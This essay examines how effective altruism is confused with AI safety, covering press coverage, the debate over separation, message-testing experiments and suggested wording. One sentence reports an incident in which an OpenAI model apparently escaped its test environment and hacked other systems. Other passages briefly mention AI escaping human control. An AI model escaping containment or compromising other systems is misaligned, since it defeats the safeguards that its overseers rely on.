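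| Question | *DC vs. Silicon Valley* | Washington Examiner, 6 November 2025 | Texas Public Radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defines the movement? | Broadly, as an approach to human suffering that turned to AI | Only through AI | Broadly, though with an emphasis on long-term welfare |
| Names another cause? | Bed nets, animals and climate in the past; biosecurity now | No | Poverty in the past; nuclear war, climate and pandemics now |
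| Main kind of link | Money and people | Money and people | Ideas |
| Evidence for the most serious claim | Mixed: named grants, but anonymous sources for "infiltration" | None that a fellow shaped the bill; good records of grants and jobs | Little: it cites no source for Dario Amodei's views |
| Labels someone who rejects it? | Can't tell, because most of the "EAs" have no names | None found | Yes, in softer words: Amodei "is considered to be aligned" |

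The answers shouldn't be added up into a score. The New York Post's article would do well on the first two questions, since it lists global health, poverty, climate change and pandemics, but its headline claim is the hardest of all to check. The Examiner's article does badly on both questions but contains more usable facts.

Texas Public Radio's explainer usefully separates effective altruists from "safetyists", people who worry about AI catastrophe without necessarily belonging to the movement. But it says effective altruists generally provide the money while safetyists do research and campaign. That doesn't fit its own listing of Yudkowsky, a researcher and campaigner, as an effective altruist. The groups overlap because effective altruists are defined by how they choose causes, and some choose preventing AI catastrophe.

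Anyone coding more than a few articles should have a second person code some of them independently. Suppose that two people ask whether each of 50 articles names another cause, and agree on 45. If each answers "yes" 70% of the time, they would agree on 58% by chance alone (0.7² + 0.3²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

(0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.76

A result of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. At 0.76, the coders should discuss the five disagreements and tighten the rule before going on. To learn whether coverage is changing, they would need to code each year's articles that mention effective altruism in a fixed set of outlets, or a random sample of those articles.

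### When the label informs and when it misleads

Reporters have good reasons to mention effective altruism. Naming a funder is normal practice, and readers would rightly complain if they learned about the money later. Scientific American named the funders behind the AI Impacts survey and included a response from Grace, its lead researcher. She said that her colleagues' beliefs about AI were more varied than people think, and pointed out that she had written a well-known piece against the case for extinction risk from AI.

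Reporters also have little space. "EA-linked" fits in a headline, but explaining how Open Philanthropy chose its grants would take a paragraph that most editors would cut.

The effective altruism label is useful to readers when it comes with a fact that matters to the story. If a reporter writes "RAND, which received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder aligned with effective altruism," readers learn who paid and how much, and can decide whether to trust RAND's advice on AI. A reporter who writes "the effective altruists at RAND" is making a claim about the beliefs of people who may simply have applied for a job there.

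It also misleads when reporters apply it selectively. A former congressman told Politico that fellows should disclose their backing, just as foreign policy experts should if a pro-Israel lobby group paid for them. That standard is fair because it would apply to any funder. Horizon and Open Philanthropy pointed out that other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for technology fellows in Congress. Reporters who name the donors behind one programme should do the same for any others they discuss.

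When someone rejects the label, a reporter can give the person's history instead. One sentence on Amodei's student pledge and his later distance from the movement would let readers decide what to call him.

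## Decide whether to separate the two, and how far

Effective altruism has no leader, so nobody can make this decision for the whole movement. Charities, campus groups and individual employees each decide how closely to tie their own work to the name. They have four main options. Here is how someone starting a course on AI risk would carry out each one.

| Option | What the organiser of the course would do |
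|---|---|
| Keep one shared identity | Call it an effective altruism course and present AI as one of the movement's own projects. |
| Keep the umbrella, but lead with principles | Teach people how to compare causes, with AI as one example beside malaria and factory farming. |
| Present each cause under its own name | Call it an AI safety course. The teachers and funders may still be effective altruists. |
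| Build a separate AI safety movement | Call it an AI safety course, and send graduates on to conferences, groups and funders that don't depend on effective altruism. |

One advantage of a shared identity is that it already exists. *General support for "General EA"* argues for the name "effective altruism" because any name would be a compromise and this one has a record of success, provided people use it as a description and don't demand that others adopt it. The Centre for Effective Altruism's policy is to lead with principles. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that he sees this year's attacks as a chance to open up, because people are now curious about the movement.

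*Some quick notes on "effective altruism"* tentatively favours separate names. It suggests that the label might put off skilled students and policymakers and so limit the movement's growth, but recommends research to check this. An organisation can rename a course in an afternoon, while building a separate movement would take years of work and require new donors.

### The case for distance

In a 2023 forum comment, MacAskill wrote that AI safety was now big enough and getting enough attention to have its own movement. It had grown up largely inside effective altruism, unlike global health and farmed animal welfare, which already had their own movements. MacAskill wanted AI safety to get significantly more resources, but he feared that it would take over the rest of effective altruism, which would still be valuable if AI progress slowed, if AI safety stopped being neglected, or if the case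 for it proved wrong in important ways. He saw how this could happen in local groups, because organisers can count new AI safety researchers more easily than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

Tom Barnes proposed something similar in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*. He drew the movement and its causes as overlapping circles and suggested that effective altruism and AI safety should grow away from each other. AI safety would expand among AI and machine learning researchers, while effective altruism would expand into other causes and become more of a movement about its own principles. It would eventually be one contributor among many to AI safety, as it already is to global health. One person replied that effective altruism is like a university, which still matters after its students graduate.

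Funding is far from matching Barnes's picture. Effective altruists provide only a very small share of the money for global health, but most of the charitable money for AI safety. If the AI safety movement separated from effective altruism, it would have its own conferences, but most of its funders would be the same.

MacAskill was mainly concerned for effective altruism. Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's work on growing the longtermist community, argued for distance between the two because she thought it would help AI safety. In *EA and Longtermism* (2023), she wrote that people don't have to accept either philosophy to care about extinction, because if dangerous technology may arrive soon, "you and your loved ones might literally die", which is reason enough to act.

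Zabel asked her colleagues to imagine waking up with no memory of the movement's history and learning that extinction might be close. She doubted they would decide to recruit people by first teaching them a demanding philosophy of doing good. She suspected the movement was losing capable people who found its ideas too abstract or too utilitarian. But she acknowledged that surprisingly many people doing useful work on existential risk had come through effective altruism, so she proposed only a medium-sized shift for a few years and wanted to keep the effective altruist route strong. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* later argued similarly that most high-priority work doesn't need longtermism to justify it.

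The word "altruism" may be a problem too. *Effective altruism is no longer the right name for the movement* (2022), by a co-founder of Microsoft's effective altruism group, points out that people who worry about the end of the world mostly fear for themselves and their families, which most people wouldn't call altruism. The post argues that the name drives away both people who would help prevent extinction for ordinary reasons and people who want to help the poor but dislike talk of the far future. It suggests either a new umbrella name, as when Google created Alphabet as its parent company, or a separate movement against extinction.

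A commenter answered with some arithmetic. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of ending the world this century, that the AI safety field can cut the danger by a tenth, and that one researcher does a ten-thousandth of the field's work. The chance that this researcher makes the difference is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

A career with a one-in-a-million chance of saving everybody saves several thousand lives on average. That is an excellent result for an altruist, but someone who cares only about their own survival would gain more from 20 minutes of exercise.

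Self-preservation is therefore a poor reason to become an AI safety researcher, although fear for their families does seem to motivate some of them. It is a better reason to support a safety law, because that takes very little effort. The post's author made much the same point in reply, saying that a cause also needs the public and governments to take it seriously. So the argument against the word "altruism" is stronger for a group that lobbies legislators than for one that recruits researchers.

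### The case against distance

Arden Koehler, who runs the web programme at 80,000 Hours, argues in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (2025) that AI work still needs effective altruism. Koehler's first reason is that nobody has a settled method for making advanced AI go well, so people must keep rethinking what helps. The second is that AI will raise moral questions too new for common sense to cover, such as whether AI systems should have rights. The third is that the field is full of money and hype, so people need a community that rewards them for doing the right thing.

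Koehler thinks effective altruism meets these needs imperfectly, but better than the alternatives. The rationalists focus more on reasoning well than on doing good, and professional AI safety circles tend to avoid big moral questions. A new movement devoted to AI could be better still, but Koehler expects it would take a long time to build and would probably fail.

Holly Elmore, who left effective altruism to campaign for a pause in AI development, replied that the movement isn't flexible about AI at all and has become "a talent program for Anthropic". Ben West answered that effective altruists usually made up less than a quarter of the trust and safety teams at leading AI companies, but over 80% of the people on the least glamorous safety projects he had worked on. Caleb Parikh said that almost everybody he considers a top contributor has the movement's values, though he admitted that he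 knows a lot of effective altruists.

These are impressions from people with strong views, and Parikh counts people who reject the label. If Parikh is right, AI safety benefits from people who care about everyone equally and take large numbers seriously. An AI safety course could teach those habits without using the movement's name, and Koehler accepts this as a reasonable strategy. Koehler's argument therefore defends the movement's ideas better than its name.

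Separation could also leave people without the habit of comparing causes. Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, raised this concern after several organisations had switched from talking about longtermism to talking about global catastrophic risks. Someone who joins because AI is frightening may never learn to weigh AI risk against other problems. If longtermism is false, and preventing catastrophes is the best cause only if it is true, an impartial altruist should switch to helping those alive today. Barnes doubted that people who had joined out of fear of AI would make that switch.

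MacAskill had made a similar point in 2022 using the example of meat. People who hear that they should eat less meat for their health may replace beef with chicken, which is worse for animals because it takes many more chickens to supply the same amount of meat. In a reply to Zabel, a commenter called OllieBase suggested that if effective altruists in the early 2010s had stopped teaching their principles and just told people that some charities were extremely effective, they might have taken much longer to notice AI.

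If everyone stopped teaching people to compare causes, the loss would be serious, but some organisations can specialise without causing it. A malaria charity doesn't ask its staff to reconsider every year whether to work on malaria. AI safety groups can specialise in the same way as long as somebody else keeps comparing causes.

### MacAskill in 2023 and 2025

By October 2025 MacAskill was worried that people were giving up on effective altruism. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) wrote that some people thought the movement had done its job by spotting AI early and could now fade away, while others wanted it to return to global health, animals and effective giving.

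He proposed a "third way", in which effective altruism would keep its existing causes and also work on the whole transition to a society with AGI. That includes problems that AI safety groups mostly don't work on, such as the welfare of AI systems, mass persuasion by AI, and people using AI to seize power. He suggested that causes beyond the usual four (global health, animal welfare, AI safety and biological risks) might fill 30% or more of introductory courses and be the main work of about 15% of members at first. He also suggested that about half of the movement's online debate might concern the transition to AGI.

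MacAskill still supported leading with principles, but he feared that this could become a cover for promoting the same old causes. He complained that, after FTX, leading effective altruists had thought too much about the brand and too little about what was true. He expected the movement to be controversial whatever it did, so he saw little point in playing down its interest in AI.

His two positions are more compatible than they look. In both 2023 and 2025 he wanted effective altruism to be more than a source of recruits for AI safety. By 2025 AI safety had its own institutions and momentum, so part of what he had asked for in 2023 was already happening. If specialists handle AI safety, effective altruists can work on the problems those specialists neglect. When he wrote in 2025 that starting a new movement was less promising than changing effective altruism, he meant a movement for those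 neglected problems, so he wasn't withdrawing his earlier advice about AI safety.

His positions conflict over how prominent AI should be in effective altruism. In 2023 he wanted AI to be handled separately so that effective altruism could offer a range of answers. In 2025 he wanted the transition to AGI to become part of the movement's identity. If half of the movement's online debate were about that transition, a journalist could reasonably call it an AI movement.

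They also conflict over recruitment. In 2025 MacAskill wrote that the shift Zabel had recommended had gone too far. AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups on campuses, and he thought this was probably a mistake, at least to the extent it was happening. So anyone who cites him for or against separation should give the year.

### When distance looks like concealment

Zabel and Barnes both appealed to honesty but reached opposite conclusions. Zabel felt uneasy about introducing people to effective altruism when she expected them to end up working on one problem. Barnes thought it "somewhat deceptive" for someone whose real motive was longtermism to switch to talking about catastrophe only for marketing.

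Both objections depend on whether the speaker's stated reason is the real one. Zabel replied to Barnes that hers was. She had first drafted her argument in summer 2022, before FTX collapsed, and had come to favour talking about catastrophic risks even more because she expected powerful AI sooner. Another commenter, Vanessa, works on technical AI safety without being a longtermist, and people like that aren't hiding their real reason when they talk about catastrophe.

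Anthropic's experience shows how playing down a connection can backfire. In a 2025 Wired article, its president, Daniela Amodei, said she was no expert on effective altruism and had the impression that the term was a bit outdated. In *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, burner2 (2025) set out the company's ties to the movement, including that Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, then sat on a trust with significant formal power over Anthropic. Amodei's rejection of the label didn't bother burner2, but her evasiveness about ties that anyone could check made burner2 trust Anthropic less on more important matters. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist agreed that the quotations were misleading on their own, but added that it is hard to look good when a journalist is searching for your most damning remarks.

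People who distance themselves from effective altruism can also hurt those who keep using the name. One participant in that discussion argued that if cautious people stop admitting their connection, the movement loses supporters it would have been proud of. Outsiders then hear about Bankman-Fried and seldom about anyone who did well.

A neutral name doesn't stop reporters from tracing connections to effective altruism either. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) traced the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's funding to Open Philanthropy within weeks of the institute's first publications. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* looked into Guidelight AI Standards, which had supported an open letter calling for slower AI development. The article traced one of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, through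 an EA Forum account from 2015, a conference talk in 2016 and a job at Longview Philanthropy.

Some of the links the Stanford Review found are weak. It mentions that Longview had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but FTX had been bankrupt for over a year when Hedley became a director at Longview in 2024. A group with a new name should still expect this kind of article, and will look better if it has already disclosed its funders.

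### Which claims could someone check?

The best evidence on whether the effective altruism label deters recruits comes from universities. Jeyapragasan's *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023) reported that AI safety programmes at MIT received about five times as many applications as effective altruism programmes, with similar amounts of outreach. The ratio was even higher among applicants with relevant backgrounds. Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge showed roughly the same pattern, though probably with smaller gaps.

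This is good evidence that technical students would rather study AI than effective altruism. It doesn't show that the words "effective altruism" put them off, because the programmes taught different things at a time when interest in AI was surging. A better test would be to advertise one AI course to two random groups of students and mention its effective altruist backing to only one group. With 1,000 students in each group, the organisers could expect to detect a fall in the application rate from 5% to 2.5%, but would probably miss a smaller one.

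Applications also don't show what people go on to do. The AI safety groups were about a year old. Commenters on Jeyapragasan's post knew people who had come through such programmes and ended up making AI more capable, sometimes because they couldn't find a safety job. Effective altruism groups have a longer record, but the answers in Asya's survey of career influences mostly reflect 2020 to 2022. Asya thinks newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly, which makes the route through effective altruism less necessary than it was.

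There is much less evidence about policymakers. A policy group could start collecting some by recording every meeting or partnership that falls through and the reason given. David Moss of Rethink Priorities said in 2023 that he knew of no study that directly tested whether it works better to talk about catastrophe or about longtermism. When his team had tested messages for organisations, the results were often surprising.

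Researchers could also test whether AI recruits lose the habit of comparing causes by asking members of both kinds of group what would persuade them to switch, then checking three years later who had. Jeyapragasan tentatively thought that the most involved AI safety students were asking how to reduce extinction risk as much as possible, but admitted that their groups had put less emphasis on careful reasoning. No such study could settle what effective altruism is for. People who value it as a place to compare causes may welcome AI safety's departure, but those who value it mainly for producing AI researchers will see a loss.

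### The choice for four actors

**A malaria charity** should present itself as a malaria charity. The deciding factor is where its money comes from. If effective altruists provide 40% of its income, and publicly breaking with the movement would cost it a tenth of that, income from everyone else would have to rise by nearly 7% (4 ÷ 60) to make up the difference. That is unlikely, because so few people know what effective altruism is that most donors aren't worried about the connection. The charity can advertise bed nets and answer honestly if somebody asks about the movement.

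It needs more care if it invites donors to effective altruism events. The Microsoft organiser used to give talks about Singer and GiveWell, and feared that listeners would later look up the movement, find it preoccupied with extinction and feel "duped". A sentence about AI in the invitation would prevent that.

An AI policy group with an effective altruist funder has good reason to use its own name, because a legislator can support a safety test without being interested in effective altruism. Many people outside the movement also worry about AI companies. Texas Public Radio describes parts of President Trump's base as worried about their power, and these people may be willing to work with an AI group but not with a movement that the administration attacks.

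The decision depends on whether the group's advice is still credible once everyone knows who funds it. One commenter on burner2's post pointed out that effective altruists expect large donations from people who own Anthropic shares, which gives outsiders a reason to distrust their proposals on AI. The group can weaken that objection by finding other funders and by opposing Anthropic in public when it thinks the company is wrong. A new name won't make the group independent if it can't do either.

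**A university group** should base this decision mainly on what its organisers know and care about. McCurdy (2023), in *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS*, observed that an excellent effective altruism group may produce more AI safety researchers than a mediocre AI safety group would. Running an AI safety group requires understanding the research well enough to talk to graduate students and professors, and someone who joined effective altruism to fight poverty may not want to learn it.

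A campus with enough organisers can have both kinds of group, as McCurdy and MacAskill each recommend. MacAskill says a typical member is about 20 and needs perhaps three years to start contributing to AI safety. A student who joins now would therefore begin around the end of 2029, too late to help with the most urgent technical work if AGI arrives sooner. Organisers of either group should say what it is for. McCurdy thinks it is generally wrong to build an effective altruism group to steer people into particular careers, and students who discover such a plan will have reason to feel used.

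**People who work in AI safety** may have several motives for avoiding the effective altruism label. *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma* (2025) prompted a long discussion of why people call themselves "EA-adjacent". Some worried about their job prospects, some disagreed with the movement about AI, and others wanted to seem objective. One participant compared it to telling someone who has only ever met Mormons that you are a Christian, which may be true but will probably give them the wrong idea.

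Above all, the answer should still seem honest to someone who later learns the person's history. Somebody who has never had anything to do with effective altruism can just say no. Somebody who has could leave a reporter very little to expose by taking ten seconds to say, "I found this job through 80,000 Hours and I still give 10% of my income, but I don't call myself an effective altruist because I disagree with a lot of what the movement says about AI."

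## Say which cause you work on: wording and the experiments that test it

The simplest way to keep effective altruism and AI safety apart is for people to say what problem they work on and what they do about it before they mention any movement. For example, they might say that they hand out bed nets to prevent malaria, or that they test AI models for dangerous abilities. They can bring up effective altruism when it answers a question, such as who pays for the work or how they chose it. Nobody has tested whether this makes listeners less likely to conflate the two, but it is easy to do and gives them accurate information.

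It helps with all three errors, though it doesn't fully fix any of them.

| Error | What naming the cause does | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the movement for the cause | The listener learns that this person works on malaria, not AI. | They may still think that everyone else in the movement works on AI. |
| Taking the cause for the movement | The listener hears a reason to worry about AI that doesn't depend on effective altruism. | They may still guess that the speaker is an effective altruist, and may be right. |
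| Carrying reputation across | The listener can judge the bed nets or the safety test without thinking about FTX. | Anyone who knows about the link, or looks it up later, can still hold it against the work. |

An effective altruism group introduces people to the whole movement, so it needs to correct their picture of it, which a bed-net charity doesn't need to do. The group has to name the movement early and then give a few of its causes, including AI.

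### Rethink Priorities' three experiments

Effective altruists argued for years, with almost no data, over whether to talk to the public about effective altruism, longtermism, existential risk or particular dangers. In 2024, Elsey and Moss of Rethink Priorities ran three pilot experiments and reported them in *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*. Small donors funded the work at first, and Open Philanthropy then added money. Its *Rethink Priorities effective altruism brand strategy research* records a grant of $88,240 for experiments of this kind. In all three experiments, respondents rated items on a 7-point scale from disliking them a great deal to liking them a great deal.

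The first experiment compared moderate and blunt descriptions of the same cause. About 1,400 American adults read descriptions of eight causes without seeing the causes' names. Each person was randomly assigned one of two descriptions for each cause, so about 700 people read each one. They then rated a movement that promotes giving resources to that cause. The moderate description of AI risk was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The blunt one described preventing threats from AI that could lead to human extinction.

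People generally liked the blunt descriptions less. The gap was large for factory farming, where the blunt version included campaigning against eating animal products, and for the welfare of possible digital minds. There was no gap for climate change or pandemics, even though the blunt pandemic description mentioned the destruction of humanity. Elsey and Moss listed AI in neither group, so the gap for AI was probably somewhere in between. The experiment can't show whether the word "extinction" caused it, because only the moderate description mentioned research and regulation, which people may like for their own sake.

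In the second experiment, about 2,100 American adults rated effective altruism, longtermism and several related ideas. One group saw only the names, another saw only descriptions, and a third saw both. Names on their own usually scored lower, mainly because more people gave a neutral answer, perhaps because they couldn't tell what the words meant. The exceptions were "effective giving", "high impact giving" and "positive action", whose names people liked about as much as their descriptions. The researchers had included "positive action", a vague phrase, for comparison because hardly anyone would object to it.

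Adding a description made people more positive about nearly everything except longtermism, which did badly in all three groups. AI safety wasn't on the list. The most useful result for someone writing an introduction is that many people have no opinion of an unfamiliar name until somebody explains it.

The third experiment compared movements and broad ideas with specific causes. About 1,200 British adults saw names and descriptions together. Moss gave four of the averages in a reply to a reader.

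| Item | Average rating out of 7 | Probability that AI safety gets the higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

The reader had asked how to tell whether these gaps are large. If nearly everyone answers 5 or 6, a gap of 0.35 means a lot, but if answers are spread across the whole scale, it means much less. Moss suggested looking at the probability of superiority, which is the last column of the table. The usual way to calculate it splits ties evenly:

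probability of superiority = share who rate A higher + half the share who rate A and B equally

A result of 50% means that neither item has an advantage. As a hypothetical example, if 42 out of 100 people rate AI safety above effective giving, 20 do the reverse and 38 rate them the same, the result is 42 plus half of the 38 ties, or 61%. That is a modest lead, since fewer than half of the people preferred AI safety. At 51%, AI safety and global catastrophic risk reduction are practically tied. The 78% result against longtermism is a large lead.

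People in the experiment did not consistently prefer specific causes to broad concepts, and Moss corrected an automatic summary under the forum post that said they generally did. Global catastrophic risk reduction is a broad category, but it tied for the top with AI safety and pandemic preparedness. Climate change action is a specific cause, but it was in the middle with effective altruism and effective giving. Only longtermism was far below the rest. The experiment therefore supports talking about AI safety instead of longtermism, but a group that works on both AI and pandemics could describe its field as reducing global catastrophic risks without losing popularity.

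Elsey and Moss set up six questions about these results on Manifold, a prediction market, and forecasters got four of them wrong. The forecasters gave effective giving a 72% chance of beating AI safety in Britain. People who write about these subjects should be wary of their own sense of what the public will like.

### What the ratings can't settle

None of the three experiments measured what respondents believed the movement does, so none tested whether naming a cause reduces conflation. A respondent could like AI safety enough to rate it 7 out of 7 and still believe that effective altruists work on nothing else.

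Respondents in the third experiment also rated every item, which encouraged them to compare. Longtermism may have looked worse beside a list of concrete dangers than it would have alone, and people outside a survey usually encounter one name at a time. The descriptions also differed in vividness. In the American experiment, the description of longtermism was abstract and referred to a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", while the description of catastrophic risks mentioned pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids.

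According to a comment in *Long termism vs existential risk*, earlier tests by Rethink Priorities found that educated members of the public reacted similarly well to longtermism and existential risk. The term "global catastrophic risk" did better than "existential risk" in those tests, so there is stronger evidence that people like that term than that they dislike longtermism.

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the 2024 experiments. The closest evidence is from the 2025 Pulse survey, in which half of the respondents rated how important ten causes were and the other half rated how much they supported donations to each. AI risk and nuclear weapons tied for the lowest support for donations, at 1.1 on a scale from −3 to +3, while cancer research scored 2.4. This is consistent with the British result, because 1.1 is still in favour on average and AI was compared with more familiar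 charitable causes. But an AI safety charity shouldn't assume that people who like its cause would choose to give to it.

### Which messages about AI work?

A group that names AI as its cause also has to choose how to describe the danger. Some critics say talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

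The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a 5-point scale, but didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In one experiment people seemed to rate the impact of those harms slightly lower, but the effect disappeared in a larger follow-up. A group that works on preventing extinction can therefore say so without much fear of drawing attention away from people who work on bias.

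It is less clear that talking about extinction gets people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least persuasive of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. This method only ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade many people. The researchers also didn't check whether anyone went on to sign a petition or write to a politician.

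Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, found a more encouraging result for frank talk about extinction. They surveyed people at a Harvard event centered on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and Yudkowsky. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

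The participants had chosen to come, and they listened to about an hour of talk and discussion. The study had no control group, and one of the researchers gave the talk. It is decent evidence that interested newcomers will listen to an argument about extinction, but it doesn't show how people who walk past a poster would respond.

The source of a warning also matters. In the first round of its focus groups, Engagious cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. The second round instead used the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and this worked with both groups. Participants in the first round supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An AI policy group can therefore describe an incident and propose a rule without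 asking its audience to trust a chief executive or accept a philosophy.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with worries about jobs and children, then using the public pressure to win rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety tests before release. This is honest if the group works on those problems or wants rules that would help with them. A group that cares only about extinction but advertises itself with worries about jobs would repeat the bait-and-switch that critics accuse effective altruism of. The strategy could also fail to win those rules, as its proponents admit, if politicians respond with something shallow such as age limits on chatbots.

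### Four introductions, rewritten

The examples below are invented. In each, the second version names the problem and the work and leaves out words that only insiders know.

**Introducing yourself**

- Before: "I'm an EA working on x-risk, mostly evals."
- After: "I test AI models to see whether they'd help someone make a biological weapon."

The first version contains three pieces of jargon, and a stranger could easily look up only the name of the movement. Replacing them with other jargon, such as "I do dangerous-capability evaluations", is hardly better. Research on climate change also supports using ordinary words. *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 5,137 Americans one of five terms. The researchers advised keeping "climate change" and "global warming" because people may respond less to unfamiliar terms.

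The other danger is evasion. If the listener asks whether the work is connected to effective altruism, "I'm just interested in technology" is a bad answer from someone who found the job through the movement.

**A charity's web page**

- Before: "We are an effective altruist organisation scaling highly cost-effective interventions."
- After: "We give families nets that protect them from malaria while they sleep."

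A visitor could read the first version without learning that the charity hands out nets. After the second, the charity could add what a net costs and where it works. Putting "We have nothing to do with AI" on the front page would mostly puzzle visitors, because so few people know of effective altruism, and it would be misleading if the charity's main donor also funds AI safety. A page of common questions is a better place to address the connection: "Are you part of effective altruism? Many of our donors are, and they support us because nets save lives cheaply. We work only on malaria."

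**A student poster**

- Before: "Effective Altruism Fellowship: global health, biosecurity, AI alignment, animal welfare, wild animals, digital minds, longtermism and more!"
- After: "You have $1 million to do good. Malaria nets, farm animals or AI safety? Eight weeks of arguing about it with Effective Altruism at [university]."

This group has good reason to use the movement's name, since the course is about the movement. Nobody will remember all seven items on the old poster, and a student who remembers only one may well remember the strangest. Three causes are enough to show that the movement has more than one. Pulse's description of effective altruism also gave three, and most people who read it reacted well.

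A short list of causes can also mislead. If half the course is about AI but the poster lists it as one of three causes, by the fourth week some students will feel tricked. The organisers should either change the course or add "about half the sessions are on AI" to the poster. A group that teaches only AI safety should advertise an AI safety course and not mention bed nets.

**A press quotation**

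- Before: "As effective altruists, we believe that AI poses an existential risk."
- After: "Companies should have to test AI models for dangerous abilities before they release them."

A reporter might well turn the old quotation into the headline "Effective altruists say AI could end humanity", and a reader could easily conclude that only effective altruists think so. The new quotation gives the reporter a proposal to write about. If the group's main worry is extinction, it should also say so plainly: "We're worried that an AI system could escape human control and kill everyone."

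Reporters cut quotations, so each sentence has to be fair by itself. A spokesperson who says "We're not an effective altruist group, though most of our money comes from effective altruists" may see only the first half in print, and will look evasive when somebody finds the grants. It is safer to disclose the funding first, in its own sentence: "Most of our money comes from effective altruist donors. Our staff have all sorts of views about the movement."

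Journalists face the same problem when they describe the link. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* states that AI safety is not the same thing as effective altruism but that the two are "deeply entangled", and explains that effective altruism sent talent and money to early AI safety research. This helps keep readers from mistaking the cause for the movement. But the article's description of effective altruism names no other cause, so a newcomer could still think that the movement is only about AI. Adding "which also funds malaria prevention and farmed animal welfare" would fix this.

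### An experiment that would test the method

To test whether naming the cause first works, researchers would need to show each person only one version and then measure what they believe. Elsey and Moss hope to run experiments in which people see a single realistic advert for effective altruism, and to study how people react to whole sets of causes. A similar design could directly measure whether people conflate effective altruism with concern about AI catastrophe.

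1. Recruit American adults and show each of them, at random, one of three profiles of an invented researcher called Maya.
   - *Movement first:* "Maya is an effective altruist. She tests AI models to see whether they could help someone make a biological weapon."
   - *Cause first:* the same profile without its opening sentence.
   - *Cause first, with the link explained:* "Maya tests AI models to see whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. Her funding comes from donors in effective altruism, a movement that also pays for malaria nets and work against factory farming."
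2. Give everybody the same short news item, which reports that effective altruist donors fund Maya's work and doesn't mention any other causes. Without this step, most people who read only about the cause would never hear of the movement and couldn't confuse it with anything.
3. Ask how honest Maya seems, on a 7-point scale.
4. A week later, ask what people involved in effective altruism mainly work on, using the same question as in the survey proposed earlier. The main outcome is again the share who name only AI. The people coding the answers shouldn't know which profile each respondent read.

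Suppose that 50% of one group name only AI, and that the researchers want to detect a fall to 43% in another. Three groups allow three comparisons, so the threshold for each should be stricter than usual, at 0.05 ÷ 3. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs:

n = (2.39 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.43 × 0.57) / 0.07² ≈ 1,060 people

If a third of the respondents don't come back after a week, the researchers would need to start with about 1,590 per group, or nearly 4,800 in all. That is realistic, since the largest of Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments had 4,800 participants.

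The cause-first group may well do no better than the movement-first group on the main question, because the only effective altruist project either group has read about is one on AI. If only the third group does better, the mention of nets and farm animals corrects the mistake, and the order of the words makes little difference. The honesty ratings would help AI safety workers decide when to mention the link to effective altruism. They would do better to mention it before anybody asks if people who read only about the cause trust Maya less after the news item than people who already knew about the funding do.

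Most of these respondents would be hearing of effective altruism for the first time. Researchers could test whether better wording can change the minds of people who already equate it with AI by repeating the experiment with students at elite universities, where far more people know the term.

A small charity can test its own wording much more cheaply by showing its web page to ten strangers for 15 seconds, taking the page away and asking what the charity does. If several say "something about altruism", the page needs rewriting.

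## Separate organisations, names and programmes, and disclose what remains

Even a group that describes its work perfectly can share a funder, a board member or a conference with a movement it doesn't want to be confused with. It can reduce some of this overlap by splitting its finances, changing its name or running separate courses, and it can publish any remaining ties. Organisations with roots in effective altruism have tried all of these, with mixed results.

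### Principles-first at the Centre for Effective Altruism

The Centre's principles-first policy commits it to promoting a way of choosing among causes ahead of any one cause. In 2024, Robinson described how the policy applies to particular programmes. The Centre considers how well conference applicants understand the movement's principles and act on them, so someone with an unusual cause can get in by making a good case for it. Forum moderators don't approve or reject posts because of the cause they discuss, and the Centre supports local groups whose members favour different causes.

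The policy doesn't promise each cause an equal share. Robinson wrote that the Centre's work shouldn't consist only of principles, because members also need real problems to work on. The heavy focus on existential risk on EA Global's main stages is therefore compatible with the policy, though it will surprise anyone who takes "principles-first" to mean balance between causes.

A fairer question is whether newcomers get a real chance to compare causes. In the Centre's introductory course, as Robinson described it, the first three weeks used global health to show how widely charities differ and animal welfare to teach empathy. The next three covered longtermism, the risks of AI and the idea that this may be the most important century in history. The final weeks dealt with less common causes and thinking for oneself. AI and the long-term future got about as much time as global health and animal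 welfare combined, and they came later, so a student could easily conclude that poverty was only a preliminary topic.
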